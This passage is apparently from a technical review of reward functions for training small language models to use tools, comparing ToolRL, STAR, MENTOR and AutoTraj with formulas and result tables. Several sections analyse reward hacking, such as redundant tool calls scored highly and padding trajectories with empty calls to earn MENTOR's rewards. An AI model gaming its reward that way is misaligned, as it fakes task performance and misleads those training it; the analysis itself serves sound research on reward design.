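$$r_{\text{name}} = \frac{|N_G \cap N_P|}{|N_G \cup N_P|}, \qquad r_{\text{param}} = \sum_j \frac{|K(G_j) \cap K(P_j)|}{|K(G_j) \cup K(P_j)|}, \qquad r_{\text{value}} = \sum_j \sum_{k \in K(G_j)} \mathbb{1}\big[G_j[k] = P_j[k]\big]$$

Here $N_G$ and $N_P$ are the sets of tool names, $P_j$ is the student's call paired with reference call $G_j$, and $K$ gives a call's parameter names. The last sum counts the values that match exactly. The program picks the pairing with the highest total, divides by the maximum possible total $S_{\max}$, and stretches the result to run from −3 to 3:

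$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{r_{\text{name}} + r_{\text{param}} + r_{\text{value}}}{S_{\max}} - 3, \qquad S_{\max} = 1 + |G| + \sum_j |K(G_j)|$$

Suppose the shop's get_price tool takes an item and a currency, and the reference call is get_price(item="lamp", currency="EUR"). The student writes get_price(item="lamp"). This call earns 1 for the tool's name, 1/2 for one of the two parameter names, and 1 for the matching value, for a total of 2.5. The maximum is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, so the correctness term is 6 × 2.5/4 − 3 = 0.75. Adding the 1 point for format gives a reward of 1.75, where the maximum reward is also 4.

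The printed formula gives too much credit in two cases. If the student sends both arguments to the wrong tool, with check_stock(item="lamp", currency="EUR"), it gets 0 for the name but 1 for the parameter names and 2 for the values. The correctness term is then 1.5, twice what the student got for choosing the right tool and leaving out the currency. *MATCH* (Liu, Yin et al., 2026) calls this credit leakage. The formula also doesn't penalize extra calls to the right tool, because the names form a set and only paired calls are scored. A student that makes one call with euros and another with dollars can still get the full 3.

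### Where the 17% and 15% come from

Qian and colleagues trained on 4,000 examples from three public datasets: 2,000 from ToolACE, 1,000 from xLAM, and 1,000 from a version of Hammer with randomised names, so the student has to rely on the tools' descriptions. They split longer dialogues into single steps and put the earlier dialogue in the prompt, much as SRL does with solutions. Their students were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. The SFT baseline used the same 4,000 examples, with reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1 added.

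They tested on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), on API-Bank, whose dialogues involve 73 tools, and on Bamboogle, whose questions the student answers with a search tool. Bamboogle grades only the final answer. The averages over the four models are as follows.

| Benchmark | Base models | SFT | ToolRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 29.1 | 40.8 | 50.4 |
| API-Bank | 46.3 | 47.2 | 63.5 |
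| Bamboogle | 44.2 | 38.0 | 57.0 |
| Mean | 39.9 | 42.0 | 57.0 |

The means differ by 17.1 and 14.9 percentage points, which match the 17% and 15% in the paper's abstract. Qian and colleagues describe them as averages in their conference slides.

ToolRL's lead over SFT varies a lot. On BFCL, the Llama model scored 44.1 with ToolRL and 44.2 with SFT. The 7-billion-parameter model accounts for 45% of the total lead, largely because SFT made it worse, lowering its Bamboogle score from 69.6 to 30.4. Without that model, the average lead is 10.9 points.

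A better form of SFT might have narrowed the lead further. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) compared SFT with GRPO under a similar partial-credit reward, using Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Their main SFT method was LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. When the training and test examples came from the same dataset, LoRA did best in 15 of 18 settings. For the 4-billion-parameter model, they also tested SFT on all the parameters. GRPO beat this full SFT but lost to LoRA on all three datasets. On xLAM, for instance, full SFT scored 80.4, GRPO 83.3 and LoRA 88.0. When the test examples came from a different dataset, which is closer to Qian and colleagues' situation, GRPO beat LoRA by less than one point on average.

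ToolRL also did little for long tasks. On BFCL's multi-turn tests, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 18.1%, and the other three models stayed below 4%. *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used ToolRL's data and a similar reward to train a student with half a billion parameters. GRPO raised the student's score from 0 to 56% on one test that requires several simultaneous calls, but its multi-turn scores stayed at 1% or below. Exposure bias is a likely reason, since the student practises only single steps that follow a correct history.

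### Changing the reward

Qian and colleagues also varied the reward for three of the models. The table gives overall BFCL scores.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.2 | 53.0 | 44.1 |
| Bonus for longer reasoning | 33.2 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| Length bonus with a rising target | 28.5 | 48.2 | 43.2 |
| Correctness from −1 to 1 | 39.5 | 51.8 | 42.5 |
| Abrupt change of scale | 38.9 | 50.7 | 41.3 |
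| Gradual change of scale | 45.7 | 53.8 | 46.9 |
| Exact match on each set of names | 40.7 | 52.1 | 39.8 |
| Exact match on all of a call's arguments | 37.7 | 51.4 | 38.6 |
| All or nothing | 36.7 | 51.4 | 36.0 |

The length bonus grew with the amount of reasoning, up to a target of 512. It lengthened the reasoning, especially in the Qwen models, but their scores fell, and the smallest model lost 13 points. Raising the target during training didn't help.

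The scale experiments are harder to interpret because the size of the correctness term cancels out in GRPO if every rollout in a group has the same format score, just as the weight $\lambda$ does in a group of failures. Shrinking the term's range to −1 to 1 therefore matters only in groups where some rollouts fail the format check, including groups where some rollouts call a tool and others reply directly.

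The smallest model changed mainly in how often it called tools. With the smaller range, its accuracy at recognising that no available tool fits the request fell from 56.4% to 16.4%, while its score on one of BFCL's main tests of the calls themselves barely changed, from 78.0% to 78.6%. The cancellation doesn't explain why the model called tools more often.

Qian and colleagues tried shifting relative weight from format to correctness during training. Switching abruptly after 30 steps lowered all three scores. A gradual change raised two and lowered the third, for an average gain of about one point. They recommend the gradual change, but a one-point gain is weak evidence when each setting has a single score.

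Granularity had a clearer effect. Stricter matching lowered scores for all three models, by 9.5 points for the smallest, 8.2 for Llama and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-3B. Llama's accuracy at writing calls fell from 74.4% to 52.0% on the same test of calls. The smallest Qwen model wrote calls nearly as well as before, at 76.4%, but its accuracy at recognising unsuitable tools fell to 12.2%. With partial credit, Llama therefore seems to have learned to write better calls, and the smallest Qwen model mainly to recognise when not to call a tool. Choi and colleagues' ToolRL baseline for MENTOR is an all-or-nothing adaptation, so it lacks the partial credit that helped here.

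### Partial credit against all-or-nothing rewards

Zhang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about partial credit in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward of 1 for a well-formed, exactly matching call and 0 for anything else, and it averaged 84.8 on BFCL's single-turn tests. Giving 0.2 for correct format lowered the average to 83.7, and giving another 0.2 for the right tool names lowered it to 82.6. They attribute the drop to reward hacking, because the student can earn partial credit without making a call that works.

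Unlike ToolRL's, their partial reward gives no credit for individual arguments. A student that picks the right tool but gets one of five arguments wrong scores the same as one that gets all five wrong, so the reward doesn't encourage fixing arguments one at a time.

Liu and colleagues provide a closer test, using ToolRL's own 4,000 examples and a 7-billion-parameter model. An all-or-nothing reward scored 60.5 on API-Bank and 53.9 on BFCL, while ToolRL's reward scored 64.3 and 57.7. Both ToolRL scores are within a point of Qian and colleagues' original results. Liu and colleagues then tried a gated reward that gives 0.4 for the right tool, another 0.3 if all the parameter names are right, and a final 0.3 if all the values are right too. Arguments to the wrong tool earn nothing. This reward scored 66.7 and 59.6. Partial credit probably helps, and withholding credit for arguments to the wrong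 tool may help a little more, although the gated reward is also stricter about arguments to the right tool.

*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) adopts the format and correctness terms of ToolRL's reward to train a much larger model, with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### STAR's similarity reward

*STAR* (Ni, Pu and colleagues, 2026) trains "super-tiny" models to use tools. Its main student model has 0.6 billion parameters. The reward, Sim-RL, is −1 for malformed output, including calls that use tools or parameters that don't exist, and otherwise ranges from 0 to 1.

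For a student's call $p$ and a reference call $g$ to the same tool, the similarity is

$$\text{sim}(p, g) = \frac{\sum_{k \in K(p) \cap K(g)} s(p_k, g_k)}{|K(p) \cup K(g)|}$$

The denominator counts every parameter that appears in either call, so both missing and extra arguments lower the score. For numbers and true-or-false values, $s$ is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. For strings, $s$ is the ROUGE-L score, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both strings in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $L$ words and the strings have $a$ and $b$ words, the score is $2L/(a+b)$. For example, "blue lamp" and "blue table lamp" score 2 × 2/(2 + 3) = 0.8.

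ROUGE-L gives partial credit to a sensible search phrase with one extra word, whereas exact matching would give it 0. But ROUGE-L weights all words equally, so "Paris, Texas" scores 0.5 against "Paris, France", even though a flight search with that argument would be useless.

To score a whole output, the program adds up the similarities of the paired calls and divides by the number of distinct calls, counting each pair once:

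$$R_{\text{call}} = \frac{\sum_i \text{sim}(p_i, g_{\sigma(i)})}{|P| + |G| - |P \cap G|}$$

where $\sigma$ is the pairing. Ni and colleagues' worked examples come out right only if $P \cap G$ contains every paired call, even an imperfect one. Their pseudocode leaves out the subtraction, which would give a perfect single call only 0.5, so this is presumably a slip.

The rewards treat the same mistakes quite differently. The reference below is again get_price(item="lamp", currency="EUR"), and the ToolRL column leaves out the format point.

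| Student's output | ToolRL (−3 to 3) | MATCH (0 to 1) | STAR (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Currency is "USD" | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Currency missing | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Right arguments, wrong tool | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Right call plus a second one in "USD" | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

STAR is the only one of the three that penalizes the extra call. But it gives no reward for choosing the right tool if all the arguments are wrong, so it gives less help to a student still learning to pick tools.

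### The teacher's role and the results

STAR uses a teacher, Qwen3-8B, to prepare the student for reinforcement learning, but not to compute the reward. Ni and colleagues first train the teacher with Sim-RL, then have it write reasoning and answers for the training prompts. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for its 100 most likely tokens at each position, with a penalty for favouring tokens outside that list. The student then trains with Sim-RL, using reference calls from the datasets.

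For the 0.6-billion-parameter student, the two stages together raised BFCL from 47.3 to 51.7 and ACEBench, another test of tool use, from 27.2 to 53.0. On ACEBench, the combination did much better than distillation alone, which reached 39.0, or Sim-RL alone, which reached 39.3. The gains shrink as models grow, and the 4-billion-parameter student gained 1.9 points on BFCL and 2.3 on ACEBench. Sim-RL alone raised the teacher's BFCL score by 1.4 points and lowered its ACEBench score by 0.2.

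Ni and colleagues also changed the reward but kept the same distilled 0.6-billion-parameter student. In this comparison, SWiRL uses a model to judge each step.

| Reward after distillation | BFCL | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 51.1 | 35.7 |
| ToolRL | 48.6 | 40.5 |
| SWiRL | 51.1 | 40.3 |
| Sim-RL | 51.7 | 53.0 |

Sim-RL beats the all-or-nothing reward by only 0.65 points on BFCL, but by 17.3 points on ACEBench. On ACEBench, the all-or-nothing reward also leaves the student worse than distillation alone did. Ni and colleagues attribute Sim-RL's advantage to its richer signal, which rewards different valid solutions.

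That may be part of it, but ACEBench also requires Python-style calls, whereas the training data uses JSON. Ordinary SFT lowered the student's ACEBench score to 2.1 because the student kept writing JSON. A large gap on this benchmark may therefore reflect how well the student can still follow unfamiliar format instructions, and it isn't obvious why a more finely graded reward for JSON calls would preserve that ability.

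### A redundant call and a valid one

Ni and colleagues give an example in which a reference prevents reward hacking. The student has already looked up San Francisco airport (SFO) when the user asks for its ICAO code, a four-letter identifier, and its number of runways. Instead of answering, the student looks up SFO again.

The call is well formed, names a suitable tool and has the right argument. SWiRL's judge, which ignores the earlier lookup, gives it 1.0. A student that trains on such scores can learn to make easy, unnecessary calls. The reference at this point is a direct answer saying that the code is KSFO and there are four runways. Since the reference contains no call, Sim-RL compares only the replies, and the student scores 0 because it hasn't written one.

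This is a single example, and Ni and colleagues don't count how often such calls occur. A judge that considered the whole conversation might also catch the mistake, but comparing the call with the reference reveals it without running another model, because whoever wrote the reference had already used the earlier result.

The same comparison can also penalize a correct call. In another of Ni and colleagues' examples, a user asks whether a website runs on WordPress, and the student calls the correct tool with the site's address. The reference call also sets an optional argument, the browser name "Mozilla/5.0", which the user never mentioned. Sim-RL gives the student's call 0.5. This is better than the 0 from an all-or-nothing reward, as Ni and colleagues point out, but they also describe the call as functionally correct. If half the rollouts in a group include the browser name and score 1,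 GRPO gives the others an advantage of −1, which trains the student to add the unneeded argument.

A student scores lower if it gets the same information through a different tool call from the one in the reference. If it finds the lamp's price by calling list_prices(category="lamps") and reading the right row, STAR gives the call 0 and ToolRL gives it −3 for correctness. Neither program checks whether the call returned the price.

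Scoring direct replies brings back the problems of comparing prose. The reference reply about the airport is "The ICAO code for SFO is KSFO, and it has 4 runways." If the student changes the 4 to a 3, eleven of the twelve words still match and the wrong reply scores 0.92. The correct reply "KSFO, four runways" scores 0.27.

### Who wrote the reference calls

Language models wrote much of the reference data that Qian and colleagues and Ni and colleagues call ground truth. According to Laskar and colleagues, xLAM's 60,000 examples come from an automated pipeline with verification, and several cooperating models generated ToolACE's dialogues. Ni and colleagues use both datasets. They also use Qwen3-32B's answers to requests that no tool fits, and 50,000 synthetic dialogues from a dataset whose name includes GPT-4.1. A student trained on these rewards therefore learns to copy other models' tool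 calls, after some filtering.

The filtering matters because the references contain mistakes. Zhang and colleagues removed examples that called tools missing from the prompt or that a program couldn't parse. This left 8,183 of ToolACE's 10,500 single-turn examples. These checks don't catch a well-formed call with the wrong value, or an argument like "Mozilla/5.0" that one model happened to include.

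In STAR, the student copies its teacher during distillation and the datasets during reinforcement learning, and the two may conflict. Training the teacher on the datasets first should reduce this conflict. When Ni and colleagues skipped that step, the final student scored 47.2 on ACEBench instead of 53.0, though its BFCL score barely changed.

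## MENTOR: rewarding the same set of tools as the teacher

ToolRL and STAR compare a student's calls with reference calls down to the value of each argument, while MENTOR compares only which tools were used. After the student finishes a problem, a program checks whether it used the same tools as the teacher did on that problem, regardless of the order or number of calls. Choi and colleagues posted the method in October 2025 and later revised the paper, adding baselines and ablations (experiments that remove or change one part of a method). Some results changed between the two versions, which helps in judging how far to trust small differences between results.

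### Avoiding tools or misusing them

Choi and colleagues first compared an 8-billion-parameter student with its 235-billion-parameter teacher. The student already called tools more often than the teacher did, but 31.6% of its calls were invalid, compared with 1.7% of the teacher's, so it needed to get better at using them.

Students trained on outcome rewards alone drifted towards not using tools. This is probably because a student that gets a third of its calls wrong often does better by doing the calculations in its own text, and GRPO reinforces whatever produces the right answer. Students rewarded for exactly reproducing the teacher's trajectory accumulated invalid calls as training went on. Choi and colleagues conclude that small models need a reward that encourages the teacher's choice of tools without dictating every step.

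Avoiding tools may not have been a mistake, though. The training tools were twelve single-operation calculator functions, such as add, divide, square root and round. A student that can add 18 and 12 unaided loses nothing by skipping the call. In the first version of the paper, outcome rewards alone raised Qwen3-8B's average on six mathematics tests from 40.5 to 45.7. Avoiding a tool would do more harm if it supplied something the student lacks, as a search engine does.

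### Three rewards and three rollouts

MENTOR's reward is

$$R = 0.7\,R_c + 0.3\,R_a + 0.1\,R_v, \qquad R_a = \mathbb{1}\big[S(\tau) = S(\tau^{\text{ref}})\big]$$

where $S$ is the set of distinct tools in a trajectory. The correctness reward $R_c$ is 1 if the student's final answer equals the teacher's, which Choi and colleagues had already checked against the known answer. The alignment reward $R_a$ is 1 if the two sets of tools are identical. The validity reward $R_v$ is 1 if all the student's calls are valid. Each is 0 otherwise, so the highest possible reward is 1.1.

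In one example problem from Choi and colleagues' prompts, two cyclists set out towards each other from cities 45 miles apart. One leaves city A at 18 miles per hour, the other leaves city B at 12, and the task is to find how far from A they meet. Suppose the teacher adds the speeds to get 30, divides 45 by 30 to get 1.5 hours, and multiplies 18 by 1.5 to get 27 miles. Three student rollouts would score as follows.

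| Student's rollout | Answer | $R_c$ | $R_a$ | $R_v$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies 45 by 18, adds the speeds, divides 810 by 30 | 27 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Adds the speeds without a tool, divides 45 by 30, multiplies 18 by 1.5 | 27 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Adds the speeds, divides 45 by 30, multiplies 12 by 1.5 | 18 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

The first rollout takes a different approach from the teacher's but gets the full score because it needs the same three operations. The third uses the teacher's tools in the same order but measures the distance from the wrong city. With these weights, any right answer scores at least 0.7 and any wrong one at most 0.4, so within a single comparison, a wrong answer can't outscore a right one by imitating the teacher.

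GRPO gives the second rollout little credit, even though it is correct. If these three rollouts were the whole group, their advantages would be 1.16, 0.12 and −1.28, and the student would learn almost nothing from solving the problem with two calls. Easy problems produce many groups in which every rollout is correct and only the tool use differs. If every rollout reached 27, and half used the calculator for 18 + 12 while half added unaided, the advantages would be 1 and −1, and the student would learn only to use a calculator for that sum.

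The alignment reward is meant to distinguish between rollouts even when all ten fail on a hard problem, and it can. But the match is all-or-nothing, so if no rollout uses exactly the teacher's set of tools, the group's only signal comes from the validity reward.

### Training and main results

The teacher, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, solved problems from a public mathematics dataset with the twelve calculator tools. Choi and colleagues kept about 1,270 trajectories that ended in the correct answer. Their main students were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion. Each student sampled ten rollouts per problem and went through the problems twice.

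Generating the teacher's trajectories took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. Reinforcement learning took about six hours with or without the teacher's reward, since comparing two short lists of tool names adds almost no training time.

Besides mathematics, Choi and colleagues tested the students on tools they had not seen in training. They used version 4 of BFCL and three collections of questions that each require facts from two Wikipedia articles, which the student looks up with a search tool. The first version of the paper gives these overall scores.

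| Student | Test | Untrained | SFT | Outcome reward only | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BFCL | 21.5 | 21.6 | 21.5 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Search | 1.8 | 2.2 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | BFCL | 28.7 | 28.6 | 28.5 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Search | 17.9 | 17.0 | 17.9 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BFCL | 21.9 | 21.8 | 30.9 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Search | 12.2 | 13.7 | 18.1 | 21.2 |
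| Qwen3-8B | BFCL | 39.3 | 40.1 | 41.0 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Search | 34.0 | 33.3 | 34.0 | 34.7 |

MENTOR beats SFT in every row, but where its lead is large, most of it can be achieved with outcome rewards alone. For Qwen2.5-7B on BFCL, MENTOR scores 9.5 points higher than SFT, and outcome-only training scores 9.0 points higher. MENTOR beats outcome-only training in seven of the eight rows, usually by less than a point. The only sizeable gap is 3.1 points, for Qwen2.5-7B on search questions.

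The pattern is similar in mathematics. For Qwen2.5-7B, MENTOR scored 27.9 and outcome-only training scored 25.4. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were 46.2 and 45.7. Each score is an unweighted average over six tests, including two AIME tests with only 30 questions each. A single AIME question therefore changes the average by 0.56 points, which is more than MENTOR's 0.5-point lead for Qwen3-8B.

The SFT in MENTOR seems hardly to have changed the models, so it can't show much about what a properly trained imitator would do. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA for a single pass through the data, which comes to 40 updates at most by the batch sizes they list. They used a learning rate of 0.0000001, while people who use LoRA commonly choose one around a thousand times higher. For three of the four students, the BFCL score moved by less than 0.2 points. Choi and colleagues take these results as evidence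 that imitation overfits and generalises poorly, but too little training seems a simpler explanation.

### The exact-matching baseline

The revised paper adds a baseline called strict RL, which Choi and colleagues adapted from ToolRL. Strict RL gives a reward of 1 if the student's whole trajectory matches the teacher's in tools, argument values and order, and 0 otherwise. They also tried two Llama students from outside the teacher's model family. These models used tools poorly at first, so all the reinforcement learning runs started with a short round of SFT.

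| Student | Method | Mathematics | BFCL | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SFT | 5.6 | 23.9 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Outcome reward only | 8.0 | 25.6 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Strict RL | 8.5 | 25.4 | 5.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MENTOR | 11.3 | 26.3 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 18.1 | 24.8 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Outcome reward only | 20.4 | 28.7 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Strict RL | 20.8 | 28.9 | 13.9 |
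| Llama-3.1-8B | MENTOR | 22.7 | 30.5 | 15.6 |

MENTOR's lead over outcome-only training is larger here than for most of the Qwen students. Strict RL scores within half a point of outcome-only training on every test, probably because its match reward requires the student's calls to match the teacher's exactly. In the cyclist problem, a student that multiplies 1.5 by 18 where the teacher multiplied 18 by 1.5 gets no match reward, because the two argument values are swapped. An exact match over several calls must be very rare. When none of the ten rollouts achieves one, the match reward is 0 for all of them and doesn't affect the advantage. If Strict RL also kept the outcome reward, as its scores suggest, it was the same as outcome-only training for most of the run.

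Strict RL is therefore a poor stand-in for ToolRL, which gives partial credit. Under ToolRL, a student that swapped the arguments would lose only part of its reward. The comparison shows that a reward is useless if it requires a match the student can almost never achieve. It doesn't show whether MENTOR's coarse match on whole trajectories is better than a graded match on individual calls.

Exact matching may also have led to invalid calls because, as Choi and colleagues describe it, the strict baseline has no validity reward, while MENTOR does. One of their later variants, which includes the validity reward and requires the teacher's tools in the teacher's order but ignores arguments, kept invalid calls about as low as the looser variants did. In the first version, too, invalid calls fell to nearly zero in the runs with a validity reward and stayed high in the runs without one. These results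 suggest that the validity reward reduced invalid calls more than the looser matching did.

### Removing and reweighting the rewards

For the ablations, Choi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B. They also measured how closely a student's use of tools resembled the teacher's overall. If $P$ and $Q$ are the shares of the teacher's and the student's calls that go to each of the twelve tools, the similarity is

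$$1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Their tables multiply the result by 100. The measure pools the calls from all problems. A student that adds where the teacher multiplies, and multiplies equally often where the teacher adds, would score 100.

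Training without the correctness reward gave the clearest result. The student still earned rewards for using the teacher's tools and for making valid calls, but its mathematics score was 24.63, below the 25.94 from outcome rewards alone. Its similarity to the teacher was also lower, at 78.66 against 82.51, even though training with outcome rewards alone never compared the student with the teacher.

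One plausible cause is that the alignment reward does not depend on how often the student uses each tool, whereas the similarity measure counts every call. If the teacher calls the multiplication tool five times and the addition tool once, a student that calls each tool once earns the full alignment reward with quite different proportions. Solving the problem correctly would tend to bring the student's proportions closer to the teacher's, because the problem requires a certain number of multiplications.

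Choi and colleagues then changed one weight at a time. With the standard weights, the student scored 27.95 in mathematics, 31.52 on BFCL and 21.08 on search questions, and its similarity to the teacher was 88.63. The table shows how much each change affected these figures, with outcome-only training in the first row for comparison.

| Change from the standard weights | Mathematics | BFCL | Search | Similarity |
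|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | −2.01 | −0.81 | −2.86 | −6.12 |
| Correctness raised to 1.0 | −0.26 | −0.58 | −1.16 | −1.92 |
| Correctness lowered to 0.5 | −1.11 | −0.77 | −0.86 | −0.42 |
| Alignment lowered to 0.1 | −0.63 | −1.01 | −1.04 | −2.20 |
| Alignment raised to 0.5 | −0.64 | −0.50 | −0.54 | +0.32 |
| Validity removed | −0.98 | −1.34 | −2.46 | −1.61 |
| Validity raised to 0.3 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.22 | −0.29 |
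| All three at 0.33 | −0.89 | −0.78 | −0.67 | −0.58 |

Raising the alignment weight from 0.3 to 0.5 increased similarity by 0.32 and lowered all three task scores by 0.50 to 0.64. Choi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between resembling the teacher and doing the task. The changes are in the expected direction but small.

The validity reward seems to matter more than its weight of 0.1 suggests. When trained without it, the student kept about half of MENTOR's gain over outcome-only training in mathematics, very little on search questions and none on BFCL. Rewarding the student for choosing the teacher's tools apparently helped little with unfamiliar tools unless the student also learned to call tools properly.

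The first version of the paper reports the opposite test, in which the student is trained on the outcome and validity rewards without the teacher. That student scored 27.80 in mathematics, compared with MENTOR's 27.88, and 30.96 on BFCL, compared with MENTOR's 31.38. On these figures, the teacher's choice of tools contributed almost nothing to mathematics, the subject in which the student had the teacher's trajectories to match.

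The results were different on the search questions, where the student without the teacher scored 8.35, below both the untrained model (12.23) and MENTOR (21.23). Another student, which earned a reward for any well-formed tool use, scored only 3.58. How often the students used tools doesn't explain these scores. The student without the teacher may have learned to avoid tools and answer from memory, but the outcome-only student also used tools less as training went on and still scored 18.13, and the student that scored 3.58 used them a great deal. One or two of these training runs may have gone badly.

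### One training run each

That possibility is hard to rule out because Choi and colleagues trained each configuration in these ablations only once. The revised scores are averages over three rounds of testing, but every round tests the same trained student, so the rounds can't measure how much the scores would change with a second training run.

Comparing the two versions gives some idea of how much the similarity varies by chance. For a Qwen2.5-7B student trained on outcome rewards alone, the first version reports a similarity of 86.84 and the revision reports 82.51. This gap of 4.33 points is larger than the 3.85 points between the outcome-only student and the one trained without the correctness reward, and larger than any difference among the weight settings. Some of the gap may not be due to chance, since other details may have changed between versions.

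The best evidence for MENTOR comes from changing the training algorithm. Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison between MENTOR's reward and a plain outcome reward with two variants of GRPO, called DAPO and GDPO. Among other changes, DAPO limits updates differently and skips groups in which every reward is the same. GDPO normalises each of the three rewards separately before adding them.

| Algorithm | Reward | Mathematics | BFCL | Search |
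|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Outcome only | 25.94 | 30.71 | 18.22 |
| GRPO | MENTOR | 27.95 | 31.52 | 21.08 |
| DAPO | Outcome only | 25.97 | 31.02 | 18.28 |
| DAPO | MENTOR | 27.71 | 31.55 | 21.40 |
| GDPO | Outcome only | 26.42 | 31.20 | 18.41 |
| GDPO | MENTOR | 28.19 | 31.79 | 21.62 |

On all three tests, the worst MENTOR student scored higher than the best outcome-only student. Six separate training runs would rarely produce this pattern by chance, so the gain is probably real for this model. It is about 2 points in mathematics, 3 on search questions and a little over half a point on BFCL. However, scores vary by about half a point between students that differ only in algorithm, so most of the differences among the weight settings are too small to interpret.

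### Five ways to compare the tools

Choi and colleagues also tried four other ways of matching the student's tools with the teacher's, all with the same correctness and validity rewards. Ordered matching requires the same sequence of tools. Multiset matching allows any order but requires the same number of calls to each tool. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping sets:

$$R_a^{\text{F1}} = \frac{2\,|S(\tau) \cap S(\tau^{\text{ref}})|}{|S(\tau)| + |S(\tau^{\text{ref}})|}$$

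Recall divides the same overlap by the number of tools the teacher used, so extra tools don't lower it. If the teacher solves the cyclist problem with one addition, one division and one multiplication, in that order, the five measures have the following values.

| Student's tools | Set | Ordered | Multiset | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add, divide, multiply | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply, add, divide | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
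| Add, divide, multiply, multiply again to check | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Divide, multiply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| All twelve tools, once each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |

Set matching scored highest on every test, and F1 came second with 27.43 in mathematics, 31.04 on BFCL and 20.61 on search questions. The other three scored between 26.98 and 27.21 in mathematics, between 30.21 and 30.74 on BFCL, and between 19.48 and 20.18 on search questions. All five beat outcome-only training in mathematics and search, but two fell slightly below it on BFCL. The five students behaved similarly during training, using tools often and making few invalid calls.

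The ranking is fragile. The first version of the paper also compared an exact match with F1, and F1 scored only 29.53 on BFCL and 15.08 on search questions. F1's search score differs by 5.5 points between versions, more than three times the spread among all five measures in the revision, while MENTOR's own scores hardly changed. Choi and colleagues also drew different conclusions in the two versions. In the first, they called the exact match "strict" and F1 "flexible", and concluded that a strict teacher is better. In the revision, set matching represents flexible guidance, and strict means reproducing the whole trajectory.

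Both descriptions are fair, because set matching is loose about order and repetition but gives no partial credit. The results support the revision's more modest claim that several forms of loose matching work about equally well. They don't establish that partial credit is worse, and ToolRL's ablations suggest that it is better for individual calls.

### What the alignment reward leaves unchecked

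A student can earn the alignment and validity rewards without using the tools' results, because the first depends only on the names of the tools and the second only on whether the calls are valid. In the cyclist problem, a student could work everything out in its own text and then call the tools to add 1 and 1, divide 1 by 1 and multiply 1 by 1. These calls are valid and complete the teacher's set, so they earn 0.4 whether or not the answer is right. A student that gets 27 this way receives the maximum of 1.1.

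To earn this reward, the student has to guess which tools the teacher used, which it could learn to do from the type of problem. Calling each of the twelve tools once wouldn't work with set matching, because extra tools break the match, but it would earn full reward with recall on every problem. This argument is based on the formulas. Choi and colleagues don't report any student padding its trajectories with pointless calls.

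MENTOR reports some evidence against large-scale padding. In the first version, students trained by reinforcement learning made few calls per question, and the number varied little. But two or three empty calls in a trajectory would be easy to miss in these figures. Counting the calls whose results never appear in the later reasoning would be a better test. With MENTOR's reward weights, padding is more likely to waste calls than to cause wrong answers, because a padded trajectory still earns much more if its answer is correct.

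### AutoTraj: a learned score for right answers only

*Guided by Trajectories* (Gong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) also derives a reward from tool-use trajectories, but its method, AutoTraj, doesn't need a reference for each training problem. AutoTraj trains a reward model to tell good trajectories from bad ones, and this model can score a rollout on any problem.

A 7-billion-parameter model attempted each of 10,000 questions twice, using a search engine and a code interpreter. Of the 20,000 attempts, 8,413 reached the right answer, and 5,938 of those also passed a quality test. A 32-billion-parameter model then tried to repair the other 14,062 attempts, and just over half of the repairs passed. This produced 7,178 pairs of a poor trajectory and its repaired version. The reward model learned to score the repaired version higher.

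The student trained first with SFT on the good and repaired trajectories, then with GRPO. Malformed output earns −1. A well-formed rollout earns 0 if its answer shares no words with the correct one. Otherwise, its reward is the overlap between the two answers plus 0.2 times the reward model's score if that score is positive, with the total capped at 3.

A rollout with good tool use and a completely wrong answer therefore earns nothing extra, whereas MENTOR would give it up to 0.4. This removes the incentive to imitate without solving the problem. But AutoTraj also offers no help on a problem where every rollout fails, since all the well-formed ones get 0, so the SFT stage has to train the student well enough that it sometimes succeeds.

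The reward model also inherits a narrow idea of quality. For trajectories with a right answer, the test that decided which ones were good was

$$0.4\,S_{\text{confidence}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{length}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{repetition}}$$

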